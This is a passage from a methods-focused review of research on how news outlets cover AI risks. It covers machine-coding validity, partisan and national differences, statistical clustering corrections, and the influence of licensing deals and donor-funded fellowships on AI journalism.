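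Researchers can hand-code a larger share of the articles from small outlets, or of those the machine marked as catastrophic, as long as every article has some chance of being selected. If they check only the marked articles, they will find false alarms but not the frames the machine missed.

Design-based learning is less dependable with small samples. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared it with prediction-powered inference on four datasets and found that both became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. This is compatible with the good result Egami's team got with 100, because that team was estimating a single percentage and this study estimated five regression coefficients at once. Design-based learning was usually the more accurate of the two methods, but on a dataset about misinformation it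 did worse than hand codes alone at every sample size, and the team could not find out why. Anyone using it should therefore report the hand-only result as well.

Both methods also treat the human codes as correct, which is hard to defend for a frame with a low alpha. Chew and Williams (2026) propose a remedy in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. Two coders label a random sample of articles, and an expert decides the correct labels for a random part of it, chosen so that articles on which the coders disagreed are more likely to be included. The expert must also see some articles on which they agreed, since both coders can make the same mistake. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the machine's. In tests, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 percent compared with using only the articles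 the expert had labeled, provided that the coders' labels were informative.

### How the model and the prompt change the conclusion

Two researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same articles if they use different models or word their prompts differently. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often this happens. They repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts for each task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human labels and once with each set of machine labels.

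Labels from even the best models led to a different conclusion than human labels about 31 percent of the time. When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one in 26 percent of cases. Sorting tweets by frame had some of the highest error rates, above 65 percent for some models. A dishonest researcher could easily have produced a false finding by choosing the right model and prompt, because in 94 percent of the cases with no real difference, at least one combination produced a significant one.

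For the 31 percent figure, Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong if it fell on the other side of the usual significance threshold, so a tiny change in a borderline result could count as an error. Errors were most common near that threshold. The study used models from 2025 or earlier and found that better models made fewer errors. Current models are far more capable, so the rate today is probably lower. Even so, on one task, a model with an F1 of 0.96 led to the wrong conclusion 16 percent of the time.

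The style of the prompt, such as whether it was detailed or included examples, accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in errors that the team could explain. Rewording a prompt can still easily flip a result, but no style was reliably better, so a researcher cannot find a safe prompt by following general prompt-writing advice.

Correction methods reduced false differences but made real ones harder to detect, in some cases raising the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. This happens because accurate margins of error are wide when the hand-coded sample is small. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try. For a study of news frames, it is safest to choose the prompt using a separate set of hand-coded articles before comparing outlets. Reporting the exact model version,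 as Allaham and colleagues did, also matters because companies update their models without renaming them.

### Using a company's model to code coverage of that company

Allaham and colleagues used an OpenAI model to code articles that they had found partly by searching for "ChatGPT". If the model missed criticism of OpenAI more often than criticism of other companies, coverage of OpenAI would look less critical than it was. They give no separate validation scores for articles about OpenAI, so their validation doesn't show whether this happened.

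A modest slant in a model's coding toward the company that made it could distort a study of predictors. Suppose that 20 percent of articles about any AI company blame it for some harm, and the model's specificity is 0.95. If its sensitivity is 0.85 for most companies but 0.70 for its maker, it will mark 21 percent of the articles about other companies as blaming them, but only 18 percent of those about its maker. An outlet that writes mostly about the maker will then seem less critical of AI companies. If that outlet also has a licensing deal with the maker, researchers may wrongly attribute the difference to the deal.

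The most direct way to check whether the model codes companies differently is to hand-code a random sample of articles about each company and compare the model's sensitivity and specificity between them. Swapping the names takes less work. The researcher takes an article about OpenAI, changes the company to Anthropic and ChatGPT to Claude, and has the model code both versions. If the labels change more often in one direction than the other, the name is affecting the result. This works best on short, ordinary passages, because a model may recognise a famous event whatever names appear in it. The same test can reveal political slant in how the model codes the bias frame, for example by changing a complaint about unfair treatment of Black applicants into one about conservatives.

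Running a second model from another company also helps, preferably one with downloadable weights so that other researchers can repeat the work later. If the two models disagree mainly about articles on their own makers, that is strong evidence of slant. Agreement is weaker evidence of fairness, since both may have learned the same biases from similar training text. Only comparing their output with the human codes can reveal an error that the models share.

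## Country and political leaning of the outlet

Comparing countries or political camps takes thousands of articles, so most researchers who have tried it relied on machine coding. One study found liberal outlets more hostile to AI than conservative ones. Another found that right-wing outlets write most about discrimination by AI, but its definition of discrimination covers complaints that chatbots are unfair to conservatives, so both findings can be right.

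### Which dangers each country's press reports

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) makes the widest comparison, covering English-language outlets in 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024. GPT-4o found some harm from AI in 16,312 of the 42,853 articles on AI that the team collected. Economic harm, which includes both lost jobs and unstable financial markets, came up in 25.3 percent of those 16,312 articles, deception and political manipulation in 18.5 percent, discrimination in 13.0 percent and existential risk in 7.2 percent.

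The existential figure helps fill a gap, since the older studies do not show how much of the news since ChatGPT has concerned catastrophe. It amounts to about 1,180 articles, or 2.8 percent of everything on AI that the team collected. The prompt contains the same wrong definition of "existential threats" as the team's six-country study, but GPT-4o evidently relied on the label instead, because in a test it found 95 percent of the 38 existential risks that human coders had marked. However, a quarter of the items it called existential were something else, so the figure is probably a little too high. If it made mistakes at the same rate in the full set, the true share would be nearer 6 percent of the articles on harm.

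"Societal risks", a category that combines economic harm, deception, political misuse and damage to journalism, was the most common category in all six regions, with shares from 43.0 percent in the Middle East to 55.6 percent in Africa. Existential risk was most common in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0 percent each, compared with 6.7 percent in North America. But about 87 percent of the European articles came from Britain and Ireland, and 92 percent of the Middle Eastern ones from Israel, so the sample does not represent either region as a whole.

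For six of these countries, Allaham and colleagues also sorted harms into the MIT risk domains. The table shows the share of each country's harm articles that mention each domain, and the average number of separate harms GPT-4o found per article.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Misuse | Discrimination and toxicity | Misinformation | Harms per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 45% | 33% | 24% | 19% | 3.1 |
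| United States | 37% | 31% | 20% | 20% | 3.0 |
| United Kingdom | 37% | 38% | 21% | 18% | 3.1 |
| Australia | 35% | 39% | 20% | 22% | 3.1 |
| India | 29% | 35% | 16% | 16% | 2.6 |
| Israel | 25% | 35% | 26% | 15% | 2.6 |

India has the second-lowest share of articles that name socioeconomic harm among the six countries, although its many outsourced service workers might lead one to expect more coverage of threats to jobs there than elsewhere. The domain also covers electricity use and concentrated power, so Indian outlets could still write more about jobs than others do, but nothing in these figures suggests it. The shares for India and Israel are low partly because their articles name fewer harms, possibly because they are shorter. An article that names fewer harms is less likely to fall in any given domain.

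Allaham and colleagues suggest that South Africa's history of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East could explain why South African and Israeli outlets report so much discrimination and toxicity. This is plausible, but in each country a single publication supplied more than 70 percent of the articles, so the pattern may reflect those two publications rather than their countries.

### Whether North American coverage is gloomier

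*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) came closer to showing which country's press is most worried about AI overall, which percentages of harm articles cannot show. The study covered 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 in 12 English-language newspapers from North America, China, India and the Middle East. For comparison, it included 4,000 articles that mentioned AI, or seemed to, but were about something else.

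AI articles in North American papers had cautionary morals more often than those in other regions, by 15.1 percentage points. Piper and Pearman used GPT-4o and Google's Gemini to write a one-sentence moral for each article and reduce it to a few keywords. They counted a moral as cautionary if the keywords included words such as "risk", "fairness", "privacy" or "responsibility". The models also rated 33.1 percent of the North American papers' AI articles as negative, compared with 12.8 to 14.7 percent in the other regions.

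North American papers were also more negative in the comparison articles, at 40.8 percent against 14.9 to 24.5 percent elsewhere. When Piper and Pearman compared AI articles of similar tone, the gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0. They conclude that most of the apparent worry about AI reflects a generally gloomier style of journalism.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks. The paper's appendix includes only prompts about how a story presents *AI*, with no separate version for the comparison articles. If the models were given the same prompts for those articles, the 40.8 percent describes passing references to AI, not how gloomy the rest of the news is. Adjusting for tone also removes part of what the study was meant to explain, since a story that presents AI badly will usually have a cautionary moral. A better test would score the overall tone of ordinary articles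 from the same newspapers, chosen without searching for "AI".

The 15.1-point gap itself is more reliable. Leaving out each newspaper in turn kept the smaller, adjusted gap between 3.9 and 6.3 points, so no single paper produced it. It is less clear what "region" stands for, because the Chinese sample consists of the *South China Morning Post* and the state-run *China Daily*, and a state-run paper may be optimistic for reasons that have little to do with national culture.

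### Left and right in the United States

Allaham and colleagues sorted 69 American outlets from their six-country sample using Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news sites from left to right. These are the shares of harm articles at the two ends of the scale.

| Risk domain | Left-biased outlets | Right-biased outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
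| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The discrimination figure is higher for right-biased outlets than for left-biased ones. Right-biased outlets may care more about unfair treatment by AI, but the two groups wrote about different victims. Right-biased outlets, which saw biased AI as "woke", complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founders as people of colour, and that moderation software flagged insults to women more readily than the same insults to men. Left-biased outlets reported on harm to people of colour, such as a woman whom police arrested when she was eight months pregnant because facial recognition had wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect. They also had a political complaint, that chatbots learn from far-right websites and repeat their hate speech.

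The misuse row covers much of the same dispute. Right-biased outlets warned of a government that would "make AI woke" or use it against free speech, while left-biased outlets warned of AI that spreads far-right propaganda and conspiracy theories about voter fraud. GPT-4o summarised the articles first, so some of this wording may be the model's. One long article about a "woke" chatbot can count in both rows, as misuse by the people who control the software and as discrimination in its answers. The lead of right-biased outlets in these two domains may therefore reflect a single concern.

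In Fox Business' *Expert sounds the alarm over an 'ever greater threat' to conservative thought*, Dan Schneider, a vice president at the Media Research Center, accused technology companies of "trying to clean the Internet of our views". MRC Free Speech America (2025), his branch of the center, reports that he told *Fox & Friends* in December 2025 that AI was more likely to strengthen the job market than to cause mass layoffs, but was already good at censoring conservatives. A coder following the four-frame codebook would mark the bias frame as present in that interview and the labor frame as rejected.

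Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, found the same theme in Fox News coverage since ChatGPT's release, along with two that the four frames would not cover. Fox mostly blamed the danger on China or on a political left pushing its ideology too far, and it expected individuals to protect themselves. Hansen calls this pattern a "red-techno scare", a modern form of anti-communism. Hansen closely read coverage from one channel and did not compare it with a left-leaning outlet, so the study cannot show that fear of China is limited to the right. Members of both American parties talk about a race with China, and their favourite outlets may do the same. A study that compares left and right should at least give China its own code under "other risk".

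Hansen also helps with a weakness in the larger study, by Allaham and colleagues. Five sites supplied nearly all of that study's right-biased articles, and Fox News was not one of them, although it reaches far more people than any of the five.

The shares also don't change steadily from left to right. The largest gap in socioeconomic and environmental harm is between two groups on the right, with 25.7 percent at right-biased outlets and 40.2 percent at right-center ones, the highest of any group. Most of the right-center articles came from the business magazines *Forbes* and *Fortune*. Combining the two groups into one "conservative" group would give a figure close to everyone else's and make it look as if politics made no difference.

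### Extinction and unreliable software

The MIT domain for system failures covers both unreliable products and threats to humankind. In the examples from Allaham and colleagues, left-biased outlets described weak guardrails, while right-biased outlets warned of annihilation or lost control. The researchers give no counts for this contrast.

In their 27-country study, existential risk came up in 9.1 percent of harm articles from right-biased outlets and 6.8 percent from left-biased ones. Environmental harm showed the reverse pattern, at 0.7 percent on the right and 2.4 percent on the left. These figures support the contrast, but they are not an independent test, because the two studies used the same source of links, period and model, and many of the same American articles must be in both.

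The gap of 2.3 points is also small, and some of the more striking figures behind it come from very few articles. In Australia and New Zealand, right-biased outlets mentioned existential risk in 23.1 percent of their harm articles and societal risk in 61.5 percent, which matches 3 and 8 articles out of 13. The total could be a small multiple of 13, but Allaham and colleagues call right-biased outlets marginal in that part of the sample.

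By September 2026, some conservative outlets were mocking the fear that AI could cause human extinction. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* dismissed Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI, as a junior employee with an unimpressive technical background. NewsBusters, one of the right-biased sites in the American sample, ran a similar complaint about "AI doomerism", but Fox News interviewed Coxon about the global threat. These articles are too few to show a trend, but they are a good reason not to treat the 2022–2024 pattern as a fixed trait of the right.

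The two studies seem to disagree about right-biased outlets. In the six-country study, right-biased American outlets had the lowest share of socioeconomic harm, but in the 27-country study, right-biased North American outlets had the highest share of societal risk, at 58.8 percent. Most of this difference comes from how the studies categorize political manipulation. The 27-country study counts it as a societal risk and the six-country study counts it as misuse, so complaints that AI has a leftist agenda raise the share of societal risk but not the share of socioeconomic harm.

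### Tone at liberal and conservative outlets

Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere (2023), in *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found that liberal outlets such as *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* covered AI more negatively than conservative ones such as *The Wall Street Journal* and the *Daily Mail*. They used software to score 7,840 articles that mentioned "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence" and were published between May 2019 and May 2021. Each article's score was its percentage of positive emotion words minus its percentage of negative ones.

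Yi and colleagues found that concern about AI worsening social biases statistically explained the difference. *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2023) reports that worries about privacy and unemployment did not. Coverage also became more negative after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020, which set off a national argument about racism.

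Counting emotion words makes this explanation look stronger than it is. An article about discrimination contains words like "unfair" and "harm" whatever its writer thinks of AI, so the count will tend to rate articles about bias as negative. The months after Floyd's death also fell in the first year of the pandemic, which made the language of most news more negative. And *The Wall Street Journal*'s more positive coverage may be due as much to its business reporting as to its politics.

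These results are compatible with the finding that right-biased outlets report more discrimination. Yi and colleagues measured the tone of all AI coverage, whereas Allaham and colleagues counted topics within articles that already report harm. A conservative outlet can cover AI positively most of the time and still devote a third of its reports of harm to "woke" chatbots. The studies also covered different years and different conservative outlets, mainly large newspapers in one and commentary sites in the other. Yi and colleagues' sample ends 18 months before the release of ChatGPT, when there was no popular chatbot for readers to accuse of being woke.

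Two smaller studies from outside the United States agree with Yi and colleagues on the general direction. The British study, by Brennen and colleagues, covered eight months of reporting at six outlets. *Making Robots Public* (Wolfson College, Cambridge, 2019) lists them as the *Telegraph*, the *Mail*, *The Guardian*, *HuffPost*, the BBC and the British edition of *Wired*. Left-leaning outlets stressed ethical problems, while right-leaning ones stressed economic and strategic issues such as automation and national security. The study included coverage of every kind, so right-leaning outlets may often have presented automation as good news. Britain's right-leaning press in 2018 therefore seems to have resembled *Forbes* more than NewsBusters.

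*Does the Media's Partisanship Influence News Coverage on Artificial Intelligence Issues?* (Chang, 2024) compared two South Korean newspapers, the conservative *Chosun Ilbo* and the progressive *Hankyoreh*. Two coders sorted 584 articles from the seven months after ChatGPT's launch, according to *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds* (Dolan, 2025). *Chosun Ilbo* mostly used a "development" frame about growth and progress, while *Hankyoreh* was more likely to use a "crisis" frame, which grouped together job losses, privacy and fake news. Human coding is an advantage of the study, but with only one newspaper on each side, it can't separate the effect of political leaning from other differences between the two newsrooms.

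Paluch (2026) tracked tone in 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets for a preregistered master's thesis, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*. Tone grew slightly more negative each year, by about 0.03 standard deviations, at much the same rate at left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. This is consistent with Yi and colleagues' result, since two groups can shift in the same direction without the difference between them changing.

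Paluch also found that in the month after ChatGPT's launch, the trend in tone turned upwards at left-leaning and centrist outlets and downwards at right-leaning ones. This finding is harder to trust, because the same method shows the trend at centrist outlets worsening by 0.258 standard deviations per day after the 2018 release of GPT-1, an early model that few people noticed at the time. Over a month that comes to almost eight standard deviations, which no real change in the news could produce. The statistical model was probably fitting a line to a handful of articles.

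### What clustering does to the results

Allaham and colleagues found a statistically significant link between political leaning and all seven risk domains. Their chi-square tests treat every article as a separate piece of evidence. In fact, articles from one outlet share editors, reporters and an idea of what readers want, so the hundredth article from *Slate* says less about left-leaning outlets in general than the first article from a new site would. This likeness is called clustering, and the design effect measures how much information it costs:

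design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of articles per outlet, and ρ is the correlation between articles from the same outlet. This correlation is 0 if they are no more alike than articles from different outlets, and 1 if they are all the same. Dividing a chi-square value by the design effect roughly corrects for it.

The 7,983 American articles came from 69 outlets, an average of 115.7 each. With a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 114.7 × 0.05 = 6.74, so the sample carries about as much information as 1,180 independent articles. With five political groups, a chi-square value must exceed 9.49 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

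| Risk domain | Published chi-square | Divided by 6.74 | Still above 9.49? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 116.5 | 17.3 | Yes |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 84.9 | 12.6 | Yes |
| Privacy and security | 37.4 | 5.5 | No |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 34.9 | 5.2 | No |
| Human-computer interaction | 17.8 | 2.6 | No |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 16.6 | 2.5 | No |
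| Misinformation | 13.6 | 2.0 | No |

The 0.05 is an assumption. The real value cannot be calculated because the paper does not break down each outlet's articles by risk. For a risk that appears in 20 percent of articles on average, a ρ of 0.05 means that outlets of the same leaning typically differ from that average by about 9 percentage points, which seems modest for a group that includes both *Mashable* and *Slate*. The result for discrimination would stay significant up to a ρ of about 0.10, but the result for socioeconomic harm only up to about 0.02.

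The design effect is larger still when outlets contribute unequal numbers of articles. *Forbes* supplied 836 and some sites only a few dozen, so an article picked at random comes, on average, from an outlet with about 340 articles in the sample. Using 340 in the formula raises the design effect to about 18 and lowers the value for discrimination to 6.5, below the threshold. This correction is probably too large for the right-biased group, because the largest outlets all belong to other groups.

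Right-biased outlets published about 460 of the articles, and five sites supplied 430 of those. With the same ρ and the actual sizes of the sites, the margin of error for discrimination is about 11 points on the 36.1 percent for right-biased outlets and about 8 points on the 24.9 percent for left-biased outlets. The difference between left and right could be chance, although right-biased outlets would still stand out from the rest of the American sample, where the figure is about 19 percent. A similar test of right-biased outlets against all others might show that the difference in socioeconomic harm is also unlikely to be chance. But a researcher who picks the comparison after seeing the figures is more likely to find a difference that isn't real.

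One site, NewsBusters, could account for much of the result. It supplied 116 of the right-biased articles, and it exists to expose liberal bias in the media. If about 70 percent of its articles fell under discrimination and toxicity, the other right-biased outlets would average 25 percent, the same as left-biased ones. Allaham and colleagues could check this in minutes by leaving out one outlet at a time, as Piper and Pearman did.

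No difference between countries in the six-country study remains significant after correcting for the clustering of articles within outlets. The sample has 12,385 articles from 105 outlets, which gives a design effect of about 6.9. The correction reduces the largest chi-square, 54.8 for socioeconomic and environmental harm, to 8.0, below the 11.07 needed for significance at the 5% level with six countries. The countries may still differ, but the sample has only three South African outlets and four Israeli ones, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

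Even a correct design effect assumes that outlets choose their stories independently, and the American right-wing sites may not. NewsBusters belongs to the Media Research Center, and Schneider took the center's complaint about "woke" AI to Fox Business and *Fox & Friends*. When several conservative outlets report the same danger in the same month, they may be repeating one organisation's campaign.

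## Owners, licensing deals and grants

Many news outlets receive money from people or companies with a stake in how the public sees AI. AI companies pay publishers to use their articles and give newsrooms grants and software. Donors who worry about the dangers of AI pay reporters' salaries, and some owners have personally invested in AI. No published study appears to have tested whether owners, licensing deals or grants change how outlets write about AI. The closest evidence is about coverage of other subjects, such as car recalls and broadcasting law.

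### Money from AI companies

News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times* of London and the *New York Post*, signed the largest known licensing deal with OpenAI in May 2024, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. In late November 2026, it still topped the list of more than 40 deals in Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026). Most publishers get much less. According to Press Gazette, a British trade publication, OpenAI was offering news organisations $1 million to $5 million a year in 2024. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) puts the number of licensing deals at about 280 by April 2026, but that includes all kinds of rights holders, not only news publishers.

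News Corp receives part of its payment as credits, which are prepaid use of OpenAI's software. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, argue that credits tie a publisher to the AI company because switching gets more expensive once the publisher has built products on the software. They also found that 17 of 24 major data deals, including News Corp's, pay nothing to the people who created the content. (*Le Monde* is an exception and gives its journalists a quarter of the revenue.) A reporter at News Corp's *Wall Street Journal* therefore has little personal reason to cover OpenAI less critically, and may resent the deal. Tani (2024), in *AI companies freeze out partisan media*, reports that the newspaper's union said it was "disappointed" not to have an agreement protecting its members' work. If the deal softens the newspaper's coverage, the pressure probably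 comes from editors and executives, who have to think about the budget.

OpenAI has also funded local news. In 2023 it gave the American Journalism Project, which funds non-profit newsrooms, $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* reports that it has since promised another $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft paid for a $10 million programme at the Lenfest Institute, which also supports local journalism. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI doubled its support in September 2026. The Lenfest fellows are engineers, and their work as OpenAI (2026) describes it is far removed from reporting on AI. They build tools to search archives, analyse public data and increase subscriptions.

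Axios has taken money from OpenAI to open local editions in cities such as Pittsburgh and Kansas City. It discloses this at the end of its report on the grants and adds that it "has editorial independence".

Publishers have reason to doubt that such money will last. Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025), based on 34 interviews with people in news and technology, reports that Google and Facebook each announced $1 billion for news over three years. Google later cut back and Facebook withdrew, which many publishers still resented. Money from technology companies could make an outlet more careful not to offend them, or more hostile once the payments stop.

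### Paid by one AI company, in court against another

Some publishers license their articles to one AI company while suing another. The table shows examples from Press Gazette's list as of the end of May 2026. Perplexity runs an AI search engine, and Cohere is a Canadian AI developer.

| Publisher | Licenses to | Is suing |
|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | Amazon | OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity |
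| News Corp | OpenAI, Meta | Perplexity |
| *The Guardian*, *The Atlantic*, Vox Media | OpenAI | Cohere |
| Condé Nast | OpenAI, Amazon | Cohere |
| CNN | Meta | Perplexity |

*The New York Times* discussed a license with OpenAI before suing it, and later signed with Amazon for a reported $20–25 million a year, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Lawsuit or License?* (2025). A researcher who records only whether each outlet has a deal would group the *Times* with *The Guardian*, although OpenAI pays *The Guardian* and is fighting the *Times* in court. It makes more sense to record each publisher's relationship with each AI company.

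If payment affects coverage, the *Times*, which has a deal with Amazon and is suing OpenAI, should treat Amazon more gently than OpenAI. But the two companies do different things and may deserve different coverage, so the researcher also needs to know how outlets with no ties to either company treat them. Even if the *Times* favored Amazon more than those outlets did, the deal could have softened its coverage of Amazon, or the lawsuit could have hardened its coverage of OpenAI, since the *Times* also has a financial interest in winning damages.

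### Money from donors worried about AI

Most of the argument about donors concerns the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that began in 2022. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes it as close to the AI safety movement. Its main programme trains journalists for three months, then places them in newsrooms for nine. The Center pays them between $75,000 and $135,000, depending on experience and city, according to its *Fellowship* page. Host newsrooms have included *Time*, Bloomberg, NBC News and *The Guardian*.

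Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, part of a public grants database, records about $26 million in donations to the center, 89 percent of it from Coefficient Giving. This foundation, formerly Open Philanthropy, manages the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members consider AI a threat to human survival.

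In October 2026 Tarbell promised newsrooms at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that the first grants went to the American public broadcaster NPR, with $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast about AI, and $250,000 for a desk covering power and influence. Tarbell's earlier reporting grants ranged from $1,000 to $20,000, while the new ones will mostly be between $50,000 and $500,000, enough to pay for a whole team. Tarbell also publishes its own newsletter about AI, *Transformer*, which a study should therefore treat separately from newsrooms that host fellows. *Transformer*'s *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as its main funder and promises independence from all its funders.

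These sums are far smaller than News Corp's deal, but they go directly to people who write about AI, so a dollar from Tarbell is more likely to affect coverage than a dollar spent on a newspaper's archive software.

The donors do not simply oppose the AI industry. An article in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), linked organisations that warn about AI to allies of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. If that link affected coverage, the coverage might be harsher on OpenAI than on Anthropic, a difference that would not be visible in a count of articles mentioning catastrophe.

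### The NBC News dispute

In the autumn of 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to non-profits that criticised it. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), an article on the news site Semafor, OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, rather than the reporting itself. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and one of Tarbell's donors was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns about AI and appeared in the story. NBC quietly added a note disclosing the connection.

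OpenAI was right that readers should have known the Institute had given money to Tarbell, which paid the reporter, because the Institute was a party to the dispute in the article. Manifund records a donation of $150,000, less than 1 percent of what Tarbell had received by October 2026, though the share may have been larger when the story appeared. None of this shows that the story was wrong, or that a reporter on NBC's own payroll would have framed it differently.

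Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Semafor that the center keeps "a strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work, and never directs "coverage, assignments, or angles". He accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media said fellows work under the newsrooms' own editors. Coefficient Giving said it had no involvement in coverage decisions. OpenAI declined to comment.

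The critics made their fullest case in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The newspaper reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It also argued that donors gain an advantage by paying for reporters when newsrooms are short of money. NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow started work.

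The review of articles is weak evidence because it gives no counts and does not compare the fellows with other reporters who cover AI. Allaham and colleagues' 27-country study found some harm in 38 percent of AI articles, so any reporter on the subject will write many negative stories. The topics on the *Examiner*'s list also do little to support the charge. They include eating disorders, data security, deepfakes, cheating, bigoted chatbots and the energy use of data centres, all of which interest many people who dismiss talk of extinction. Only the stories about models that mislead users to pursue their own ends come close to the catastrophic frame.

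The argument about staffing is stronger because it doesn't require anyone to give a fellow orders. Tani thinks fellows have done good work, some of it favourable to AI and some critical of both Anthropic and OpenAI. But he advises editors to think twice before accepting reporters whose pay comes from an organisation with "an ideological point of view" on a major story. Semafor itself hosted a fellow, but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

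### How money could change a frame

Money can affect coverage in at least four ways. An owner or donor can tell journalists what to write. Journalists can avoid stories that might upset whoever pays them. A donor can influence who gets hired. Money can also pay for more reporting on one subject without changing how anyone writes about it.

| Source of money | Most plausible mechanism | What a content analysis might find |
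|---|---|---|
| Owner with money in AI | Direct instruction or self-censorship | Similar changes at all the owner's outlets |
| Licensing deal | Self-censorship, mainly by editors | Fewer frames that blame the paying company, with no change for its rivals |
| Company grants and credits | Self-censorship | Softer coverage of the donor, mainly at newsrooms that depend on the money |
| Fellowship | Choice of who is hired | More articles on AI risk, mostly under the fellow's name |
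| Reporting grant | More reporting on one subject | More articles on that subject, framed much as before |

Owners are the most plausible source of direct instructions about coverage, because they can replace an editor. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought *The Washington Post* in 2013, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, bought *Time* in 2018. Amazon and Salesforce both sell AI. An AI company with a licensing deal can't replace an editor, but it can decline to renew the deal, and an editor who knows that may hesitate over a critical story even if the company never contacts them.

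Self-censorship is hard to detect because it mostly results in articles not being written. A statement of editorial independence like Axios's could be entirely true even if the outlet's journalists censored themselves.

If Tarbell's firewall works as Crosson says, it prevents direct instruction. It doesn't affect hiring, because Tarbell gives applicants a work test and interviews them before any newsroom does, and it doesn't affect the choice of subject. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) lists six areas in which the center was offering reporting grants in June 2026, including the effects of AI on labor, its use by governments and militaries, and the accountability of leading AI companies. If those grants lead to more articles about lost jobs, labor frames will become more common even if nobody tells reporters how to write.

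Tarbell's appeal to donors on the fundraising site Manifund also lists problems it hopes to change in AI journalism, including journalists' scepticism that transformative AI could arrive within 20 years. A donor could reasonably conclude that fellows will be less sceptical than the average reporter, but the appeal isn't evidence that the programme achieves this aim.

### Evidence from other subjects

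Licensing deals have led some publishers to let OpenAI collect their articles. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that 484 websites stopped blocking the program that collects text for OpenAI between August 2023 and October 2024, and many of them belonged to publishers with deals. Because those publishers had agreed to sell this access, the change doesn't show whether their reporters began covering the company more favorably.

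The strongest evidence on ownership comes from American local television. Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain studied 743 stations in 2017, when Sinclair Broadcast Group, known for its conservative politics, bought some of them. They used transcripts to compare the purchased stations with others in the same markets, before and after the sale. Under Sinclair, the share of coverage about national politics rose by about 3 percentage points, or roughly a quarter of the usual level, while coverage of local politics fell. The stations' language also moved to the right. Audiences shrank slightly, so Sinclair was probably not simply giving viewers what they wanted.

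The study shows that an owner can change the news within months. This finding applies to a newspaper owner with AI investments only if that owner takes a similar interest in daily coverage. Sinclair sends its stations centrally produced segments, and many newspaper owners do nothing similar. The study is even weaker evidence about licensing deals, since OpenAI cannot require *The Wall Street Journal* to run an article that OpenAI supplies.

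Rappaz, Bourgeois and Aberer (2019), in *A Dynamic Embedding Model of the Media Landscape*, studied ownership on a much larger scale, using 588 million mentions of news events by 7,278 outlets between 2015 and 2018. They found that outlets within large broadcasting groups covered increasingly similar events. Their model records which events an outlet covered but not how it described them. The similarity also need not come from pressure from the owner, since outlets with the same owner often share reporters. It is still a good reason to treat all of an owner's outlets as one cluster.

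A study of newspaper coverage of the 1996 Telecommunications Act deals more directly with framing. The Act let one company own television stations reaching 35 percent of American households, up from 25 percent. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Craig Hertzman found that newspapers whose owners stood to gain from this change wrote less about its drawbacks than other newspapers did. This is emphasis framing, and the parallel would be a newspaper that plays down the case for regulating AI because its owner sells AI. The study covers only one law. It is also weaker evidence of cause than the Sinclair study, because it compares different newspapers at the same time, and companies with many television stations may differ from other newspaper owners in other ways that affect coverage.

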